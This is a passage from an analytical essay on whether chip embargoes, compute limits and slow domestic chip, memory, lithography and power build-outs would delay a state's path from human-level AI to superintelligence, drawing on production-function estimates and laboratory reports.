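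The model's key quantity is physical headroom, which is the compute that the infrastructure can support divided by the compute that human-level AI needs, measured when the software would otherwise reach human level. Burtsev assumes, for illustration only, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI and that the infrastructure's capacity grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario where he applies these limits, software alone would take about twelve years to get from human level to superintelligence.

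With a headroom of 8, the hardware never delays the software, because capacity grows about nineteenfold in those twelve years and 8 times 19 is more than 100. With a headroom of 2, the hardware is sufficient for human-level AI but runs short before superintelligence, which arrives almost four years late by the model's equations. With a headroom of 0.75, the hardware is too small even for human-level AI, which arrives about fourteen months late, and superintelligence arrives nearly eight years late.

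Faster software progress makes the shortage worse. In Burtsev's most explosive scenario, software could go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, but infrastructure hardly grows in that time. With a headroom of 8, which was ample in the slower scenario, the same equations now put superintelligence about ten years after human-level AI. Even if capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total compute recently has, the wait would be more than two and a half years. A state under a complete embargo, with no growth in capacity, would never reach superintelligence.

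All of this depends on the hundredfold increase, which Burtsev chose as an example and did not estimate. The figure is meant to be net of software improvements that get more out of each chip. People who think an explosion on fixed hardware is possible are in effect assuming that the net figure is far lower. If better software cut the need for compute as fast as greater capability raised it, a headroom of 1 would be enough, and no embargo on new chips could hold the state back. The model is useful mainly for showing that rapid software progress can't overcome a limit on chips unless it saves compute.

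Under the model, a state with brilliant researchers but few chips might also design an AI that only its rival has the hardware to run. The rival would then have a strong reason to steal the design.

### A ceiling, a limit on use, or a delay

People who say that resources still limit a state may mean that it can never build AI above a certain level, that it can build the AI but not quickly turn it into military or economic power, or that it will get there years late.

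The claim about a ceiling is the hardest to defend. Some ceiling surely exists, and the other camp accepts this. Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes a very distant one. Ceilings that come from natural laws also apply to both rivals. To stop a state from reaching superintelligence, the ceiling would have to be specific to its own stock of chips and so low that no possible software could make those chips sufficient, and nobody has shown that such a ceiling exists. Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of chips, energy and minerals among the possible bottlenecks, but they also list more efficient AI and large-scale construction as ways around it, and they leave open whether it would halt progress for years or only slow it.

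Resource limits could cause a state to lose a race even if they don't prevent it from building superintelligence. If a rival has equally good software and ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the same superintelligence.

The best-known defenders of the claim about turning AI into power are the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their essay AI as Normal Technology argues that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI from its effects on society, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. Factory owners, for example, first used electricity to replace the steam engine and gained little from it. They needed 40 years to work out that they could rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. New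 medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which no amount of computation in a laboratory can replace. However, Narayanan said the framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, and he gave self-improving AI as an example of what might cause one.

These frictions are real, but they mostly don't involve chips. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) deny that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and they think rival states can match the leading AI systems within months. Their views therefore give little support to the claim that a chip embargo would be decisive.

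How much the frictions protect anyone depends on what a state wants to do with its AI. A state that wants a richer economy has to reorganise millions of workplaces, and one that wants better missiles or drones needs factories and trials. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that AI products have to be used in real conditions before their makers can learn from the failures, and a weapon is at least as likely as a self-driving car to fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Sabotage is quicker because, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. A state whose AI is extremely good at hacking could therefore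 do a rival great damage long before the same AI had built it any factories.

The other camp accepts some of this, since even Aschenbrenner's century of military progress in under a decade would take years. But the prediction that the leading state will permanently dominate all others requires it to turn AI into power faster than its rivals can respond, and the frictions are a serious objection to that. Slow conversion does not clearly favour either side in a race. It gives a state that falls behind longer to catch up before the leader can overpower it, but it also makes it harder for that state to use its own AI to build the chip industry it lacks.

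The remaining argument is that limited resources would delay a state. This matters most to a state in a race, and it is also the argument that the other camp accepts most readily. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* already allows for a delay of several years. The two sides dispute whether that delay would harm the state.

Clinical trials and the laws of physics slow both rivals, whereas a missing supplier may slow only one. Even a one-sided delay can be harmless. Suppose two states are level when an embargo cuts one of them off from new chips. The other still receives chips every month and will reach superintelligence in two years. The embargoed state starts building the chip plant described at the beginning of this section, and its AI cuts the time needed from four years to three. If the state needs the new chips to reach superintelligence, it loses by at least a year, even though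 its AI did all the thinking instantly. If it can reach superintelligence in eighteen months with the chips it already has, it wins, and the plant opens a year and a half later.

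## Whether automated researchers can make up for scarce computing power

An embargoed state may be able to reach superintelligence on its old chips, without waiting for a new chip plant. That depends largely on how well extra AI researchers can make up for the experiments it can't run. A researcher with little computing power can think longer before each run, try an idea on a smaller model first, or stop a run that is going badly. These methods may save a great deal of computing power, or the savings may soon run out. If they run out, another million AI researchers would mostly add to the number waiting to use the same machines.

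Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives output for any mix of inputs. The version in this debate assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or automated), and Y is the pace at which software improves. All three start at 1, so L = 10 means ten times the original labour. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the start, and if a company has divided its research budget sensibly, a equals compute's share of that budget. The exponent ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1.

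With a frozen stock of chips, K stays at 1. If a is 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −1, L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The same happens at any negative ρ, but more slowly when ρ is close to zero. As L^ρ shrinks, Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), and no amount of labour can raise it above that limit. The limit is 2 times the starting pace at ρ = −1, 4 times at ρ = −0.5 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(K × L), which has no limit as labour grows, and the same is true at any positive ρ.

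The table gives the pace of progress on fixed chips, as a multiple of the starting pace.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | no cap |

Davidson and Houlden assumed the 900-fold increase for the first day of full automation. With that increase, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 15, but with a tenfold increase they differ by a factor of less than two. A laboratory that has added only a modest amount of AI labour may therefore not know which row describes it.

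The caps limit how fast software improves, but software could still improve a great deal under a high cap. At 32 times the old pace, a state would make a year's progress in about eleven days, at least until improvements became harder to find. Merely doubling the old pace would hardly produce an explosion.

In a race, a state's chips also affect how fast it moves relative to its rivals, because the cap on software progress is proportional to experimental compute, K. If two rivals both have unlimited AI labour, the one with a tenth of the other's experimental compute improves its software a tenth as fast at any negative ρ. At ρ = 0, with equal labour on both sides, it would improve its software about a third as fast.

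Compute's starting weight, a, matters nearly as much as ρ, though it gets less attention. Raising it from half to two thirds lowers the caps from 2, 4 and 32 to 1.5, 2.25 and 7.6.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

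Their method relies on prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the ratio about the same. The elasticity σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in the relative price.

Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58. At that value, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee if its relative price halved. The estimate is far above 1, so there would be no cap on what AI labour could do with a fixed number of chips.

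As models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, because a technique that works on a tiny model can fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, with a constant to allow for learning from smaller runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

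The two results differ because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which looks like substitution of computing for researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on them, as they would if researchers' labor could not replace experiments.

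Whitfill and Wu show that the conditions for an explosion depend on which measure is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires roughly the earlier condition on r, that research returns outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, even with a fixed research effort. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

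The measure based on experiments depends on research compute relative to the size of a state's own training runs. By this measure, a state with a tenth of its rival's chips could run as many experiments near its own frontier as the rival could near its frontier, each a tenth of the size. Its research would be no slower, but its models would be smaller, and adding AI researchers would not help it catch up.

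Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. If the true ratio was constant but different, the estimates of σ would still hold. If it changed, both could be wrong, and the one based on experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as a control and as part of the quantity to be explained. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

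Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version to believe. The data for raw compute are better. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and instead it reduced the estimate to almost nothing.

### Whether experiments can get cheaper

Economists have many more estimates of σ for ordinary industries, and sceptics of a software explosion have used them. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a cap of about 5. Epoch AI has argued that substitution this weak would end an explosion early. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply caps from about 2 to 100.

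Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. They also count workers without allowing for workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one. Over longer periods σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That can take an industry decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

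A stronger reply is that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the supply of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is frozen. A sceptic could respond that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains don't increase their number. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

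That history is strong evidence against a σ of zero. If research required near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion to staff, having fewer experiments should have slowed progress no matter how many people the companies hired. The history is weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because research staff multiplied over the same years and could have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

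Davidson also works backwards from the maximum speed-up that each value of ρ implies. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers using today's chips could speed up software progress by at most a factor below ten, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below thirty, because they could design better experiments, optimise every layer of the software and start with better ideas. Washing-machine factories offer no comparable options. He therefore prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0. His argument rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply say the maximum speed is low.

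Finally, he replies that a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every route to better AI. If experiments on large models require too much compute, developers might still make progress by building better tools around existing models or by using AI to produce better training data.

Davidson concludes that a lack of chips would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it after software had improved by a few powers of ten. He thinks the ρ of 0 assumed in his earlier report with Eth was probably a little too high. He says a ρ of 0 and a ρ of −0.2 give similar results until labour has grown at least a thousandfold, though the table already shows a threefold difference when labour has grown 900-fold. He very tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

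In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued for doubt about an explosion, without claiming that one is impossible. They think the evidence is too poor for anyone to be confident, and that the usual way of estimating r leaves out something important.

One common method compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of research papers. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as shortcut connections, which came from image recognition. Figures from companies leave out academic research. For software progress, researchers usually have only an average rate over many years and have to assume that it was constant. The underlying equation was meant for whole economies that grow by a few percent a year. It leaves out the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes, and it does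 not show how many researchers an AI that is twice as clever is worth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of r, based on papers, of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Another estimate uses OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Compute is given a weight of two thirds, based on a guess at its share of research spending, so combined research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96.

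All of these figures describe a world in which compute and labour were both growing. On a frozen stock of chips, only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill set σ at 1, the same value that Davidson and Houlden use, and with two thirds of the weight on compute, a doubling of AI labour raises research input by only a third as much, in proportional terms, as doubling both inputs would. The returns that matter are therefore (1 − 2/3) × r. This cuts 1.89 to 0.63, 1.26 to 0.42 and 0.96 to 0.32. The arithmetic is right, and all the central estimates do fall below 1. (The top of the range for language models, 3.21, ends up at 1.07.)

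So an explosion on fixed chips can fail even if research speed has no cap. Davidson and Houlden also lowered r because compute for experiments would stop growing, but only from 4 to 3. Much of the difference between the two camps comes from the size of this correction, not from σ.

The correction assumes that better software does not let researchers run more useful experiments, which Davidson denies. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would double together and no correction would be necessary. A smaller increase in experiments could still be enough for progress to accelerate. If the true r is 1.89 and compute's weight is two thirds, each doubling of efficiency would have to yield at least 23% more useful experiments. With an r of 1.26 it would have to yield at least 61% more, and with an r of 0.96 even a full doubling would not be enough.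 Nobody has measured the actual increase, which may matter more than any other number in the debate for a state cut off from chips.

Spending patterns don't show how well researchers can substitute for compute. Most research compute does not go to final training runs, as the figures from OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax showed, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A company might spend this way because its research can't do without the compute, but it would also spend heavily on experiments if they were a cheap substitute for researchers' time. In that case, it might manage tolerably well with fewer chips and more researchers. The spending does suggest that a is large, which lowers the caps if ρ is negative.

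A state short of computing power may also be unable to benefit fully from many efficiency improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. Nearly all the rest came from changes whose benefit grew with the size of the training run.

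Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A state with T = 10 that improves its algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles its capability from 50 to 100. If its AI researchers then improve the algorithms further, even to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until new chips arrive, because the state's training runs are too small to exploit the better algorithms.

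But past progress may have favoured large runs because the people doing the research expected more chips every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would get the most out of a fixed stock. A state under embargo would have every reason to look, and it might find some. (It might also find that there are not many.)

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues test for a self-sustaining acceleration without needing to know σ. They trace a small gain in AI capability through the research process to see whether it leads to a larger one. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable on the same chips. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in the one before it. Progress accelerates without any new chips or staff if the product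 of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

They use a value of 1 for the link from effort to algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the link from algorithms to capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into a single scale. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

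They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

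Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. Even an accurate figure would make the loop look stronger than it is, because making people faster at their own tasks does not speed up the experiments they wait for. So the true number for this period was probably below 9%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and another estimate is tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. At the 1.5-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the threshold would rise to over 40%. The calculation does not rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has not.

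They are more confident about the direction. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. The models it released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. An average over the whole period would hide a recent rise, so the latest models may add more than 9% per point.

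All these measurements come from companies whose stock of chips was growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI could contribute less to research if compute for experiments, or for running the AI researchers, failed to keep up. A state with a fixed stock of chips should therefore expect a lower figure than Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes another feedback loop, in which better AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips improve the AI further. An embargo breaks this loop by preventing the state from buying chips.

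Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. The standard equation doesn't separate the two, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher alive. In Tadepalli's model they couldn't, because there would be some tasks that none of them could do.

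Progress explodes only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI gets faster at the tasks it can already do, but human researchers still limit the pace of the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. This second problem is a particular risk for a state short of chips, which could have an AI able to do every research job but too few chips to run enough copies to be useful.

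Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. For leading models, this length has doubled about every four months since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software and the rest to compute. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in the tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. By this measure, the returns to capability are 3.45, well above the required value of 1.

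Tadepalli puts the returns to efficiency at only 1.07, dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 (both continuous rates). When the inputs varied at random across the range of published estimates, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the weaker returns of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier result. The outcome also depended heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, with no explosions in the slowest fifth of cases and explosions in 85% of the fastest fifth.

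As Tadepalli stresses, this model leaves out experimental compute. Its chips are used only to run AI researchers, who never have to test anything. The denominator of 0.86 also counts staff but not the growth of compute. Replacing it with Ho and Whitfill's 1.15, which counts both, would lower the returns to efficiency to 0.8. The 49% is therefore better read as the probability that AI labour could keep multiplying on fixed chips under the favourable assumption that experiments are never a constraint.

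### What the laboratories report

The companies can see their own research directly, but they have described it inconsistently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, and people were still involved.

Later that month, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said when introducing the next model that researchers and models were working together "to advance capabilities faster", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. By the end of November he had told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving AI was driving the recent leap in Google's models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's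 *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes.

These statements could both be true, because AI can speed up coding a great deal without speeding up the whole process much. The situation may also have changed, since Google released three more models after Argon. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes a number, because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while the November remark came from an executive discussing the company's position against its competitors. Kavukcuoglu also named computing infrastructure and custom chips among Google's advantages, and Google's parent company expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Much of that will serve customers, but Google is clearly not acting as if better software will let it stop buying chips.

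OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose alongside the use of coding agents, but the company's available compute also grew significantly, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from more AI labour and how much from more chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. It describes compute as another "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish, which is what the production function predicts if ρ is negative. People were also still guiding the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

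Anthropic's figures are the most dramatic. Besides the fourfold gain in the staff survey, Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day. In May 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic has also sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. Tadepalli would have used the individual ratings to measure capability directly, but Anthropic published only the totals.

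None of these companies has reported what happens to research when AI labour grows and compute does not. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks public records on small optimisation problems, including the fastest times to train a small language model and a simple image classifier. AI contributed to both of those records, but neither shows a clear change in the rate of improvement. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results, by contrast, has sped up. Runs on problems this small need little compute, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain why plentiful AI labour has not clearly sped up progress on the two training records. The easy gains may already have been made.

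A proper test would vary research labour and computing power separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. They would also test how much of past software progress came from better data, and how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If the methods do carry over, that would support Davidson's claim that experiments can be done with less compute. But testing this at full scale takes a frontier-sized training run, so only a few organisations could do it.

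Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar randomised trial, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Tadepalli most wants a better measure of how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

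The size of the trial matters as much as its design. If AI has made research labour four times as plentiful, as Anthropic's staff survey would suggest, the formula with equal weights predicts that research on fixed chips would go 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −1 and twice as fast at ρ = 0. No laboratory measures its progress precisely enough to tell those apart. With 900 times the labour, the predicted speed-ups are 2 and 30, and the difference would be obvious within months. A company could run a smaller version of this trial now by holding one team's experimental compute fixed and giving it a hundred times as many AI researchers. The same formula then predicts a speed-up of 2 at ρ = −1 and 10 at ρ = 0.

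## How fast a state could build the supply at home

If better software cannot make up for missing chips, the state has to get more chips, and the safest way is to make them at home. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will have domestic supply chains within a handful of years. That sounds compatible with the building times in an economic model published by the American research organisation RAND (Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*), which are 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

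Those times are for single projects, but a supply chain consists of many, and some can't start until others finish. A state can build a power station and a chip plant at the same time, but it can't equip the chip plant until it has the machines. If it needs five years to learn to make the machines and three more to build the plant, the chips are eight years away.

Sytsma also used building times to estimate how fast a state could close a gap in hardware if nothing else intervened. At the rates he considered, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about threefold in two to seven years. In his model, the leader can also reinvest its extra income in more hardware, and if that effect is strong enough, the gap never closes even if the follower keeps building steadily.

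### American chip plants

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best test of how fast a rich country can bring chipmaking home, because the company already had the process, the customers and access to every machine it needed. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that developing a new generation of process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. So copying a working process takes three to five years, and developing the next one adds about two.

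The Arizona plants fit these figures. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and its first plant there reached volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The second plant is built and is now receiving machines, with volume production due in the second half of 2027. TSMC had planned to start it in 2028 but moved the date up because American customers pressed it to (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Those customers, some of the richest companies in the world and all short of chips, gained perhaps a year. After the machines are installed, TSMC may still need up to a year to qualify the production lines, because an advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps that engineers have to validate again at the new site (TrendForce, 2025). Machines will start to arrive at the third plant in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona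 expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

These plants still produce a small part of the total. UDN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, which relays a New York Times report from December 2026, quotes an industry analyst's estimate that Arizona makes about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. The Arizona process is also about two generations behind Taiwan's best, and the second plant will open about two generations behind as well, because Taiwan's process will have advanced by then. The gap is partly deliberate, since Taiwanese rules require TSMC's foreign plants to stay at least one generation behind to give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan.

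The United States also cannot finish an AI chip from the wafers it makes. Nvidia's Arizona-made processors still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. TechNews' *晶圓在美、封裝在台！「美國製造」AI 晶片的骨感現實，關鍵環節仍斷鏈* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the other step that depends heavily on Asia. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand packaging capacity in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). TSMC's full plan for its Arizona site now totals $265 billion and covers ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. It broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December.

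So a "handful of years" is about right for building one American plant that copies a foreign process and uses foreign machines. Seven years after the announcement, the United States will have two such plants and probably no complete supply chain. A government that thought its survival was at stake would spend more and waive more rules than the United States does now, but Wei told investors in April that TSMC was already pulling in equipment as fast as it could and that supply was still very tight.

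### China's chips and memory

China has the opposite problem. It has its own companies at nearly every step, and most of them are behind.

Rhodium Group's pessimistic estimate is that China would make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027, assuming Huawei gets a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity for them. If half the capacity went to AI chips and half of the processors worked, there would be enough for more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. So in the best case China would match that number about two years after Nvidia, with weaker chips, and only if it had enough memory for all of them.

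China's worst shortage is in memory, but it also has a good record of catching up there. In 2015 it depended entirely on foreign suppliers. The Chinese firm CXMT now ships ordinary memory that is two to three years behind the best, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024. The AI boom has helped CXMT because Korean and American firms moved production to high-bandwidth memory, which made ordinary memory scarce and expensive. CXMT's revenue surged as a result, just before its stock market listing in July 2026.

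High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to connect many thin chips vertically, and CXMT may miss its 2026 target for it. But CXMT nearly caught up in ordinary memory in about ten years, so it will probably learn to make high-bandwidth memory too. The shortage therefore looks temporary, though it could easily last until the end of the decade. CXMT made its progress with foreign machines, however, and both it and the processor maker SMIC still rely on foreign firms to maintain such machines.

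Chinese toolmakers are replacing some of those machines. Sales by China's five largest toolmakers have lately grown at 36% a year, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have shrunk by 3% a year. If the whole market followed these rates, local firms' share would rise from a quarter to half in a little over three years. At the end of 2025 Naura became the third-largest supplier in the Chinese market for tools other than lithography machines, ahead of Tokyo Electron and America's KLA. But market share is a poor measure of independence because a plant needs every tool on the line, and Naura's range lacks the most important one, the lithography machine.

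### Lithography

ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first extreme ultraviolet prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips made with the method in 2019. China started later but knows that the method works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. It could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

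Even with a machine that can print one good chip, China would still have to make it reliable enough to print chips all day for months. It would then need dozens of these machines, and a year or so to qualify the production lines. Huawei's alternative, stacking circuits vertically, is not due before 2030 either. China would need some luck to make large numbers of chips much better than its present ones before the early 2030s by any route, unless AI speeds up the work or somebody sells it the machines.

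That is perhaps five or six years from now, and much more than a handful of years after China's difficulties with lithography began. Whether it counts as failure depends on when AI research is automated. If that happens in 2028, China will go through the decisive period with 7-nanometre chips, but by 2035 the lithography gap may have closed.

### Electricity

Since 2010 China has added an average of 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year and the United States about one, according to the RAND working paper *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025). The American figure exaggerates the contrast because it subtracts old plants that closed, and in some years closures exceeded additions.

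Two power lines make a fairer comparison. Chinese firms took less than three years to build the Jinping–Sunan line, which carries 7.2 gigawatts 1,287 miles from the dams of Sichuan to the east coast. The TransWest Express line, meant to carry 3 gigawatts of wind power 732 miles from Wyoming to the American Southwest, took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. Almost all of that time went on permits, environmental reviews and negotiations between jurisdictions, which the government could shorten by changing the law, with or without advanced AI.

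Even if a state changed the law, it would still need transformers and gas turbines, which are in short supply. In March 2026, *Counting Atoms* (2026) reported waits of 128 to 144 weeks for transformers, or about two and a half years, and order backlogs for gas turbines that ran into 2029. These figures are rough because they come from an essay, but few other sources quantify the shortage. Rhodium Group gives no waiting times but agrees that full order books and long queues to connect to the grid will make it hard to add much supply before 2030 beyond what companies already plan. New kinds of nuclear and geothermal power may help in the 2030s.

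An American government in a hurry could cut off other users of electricity and give the power to data centres, or send every available turbine to them first. Voters would hate it, but the electricity already exists. China has no similar way to overcome a shortage of chips, though it has wasted a good deal of its own renewable power because wind and solar farms have grown faster than the lines that carry their output. A shortage of electricity would therefore probably raise the cost of advanced AI for the United States and delay it, but not prevent it.

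### Refined minerals

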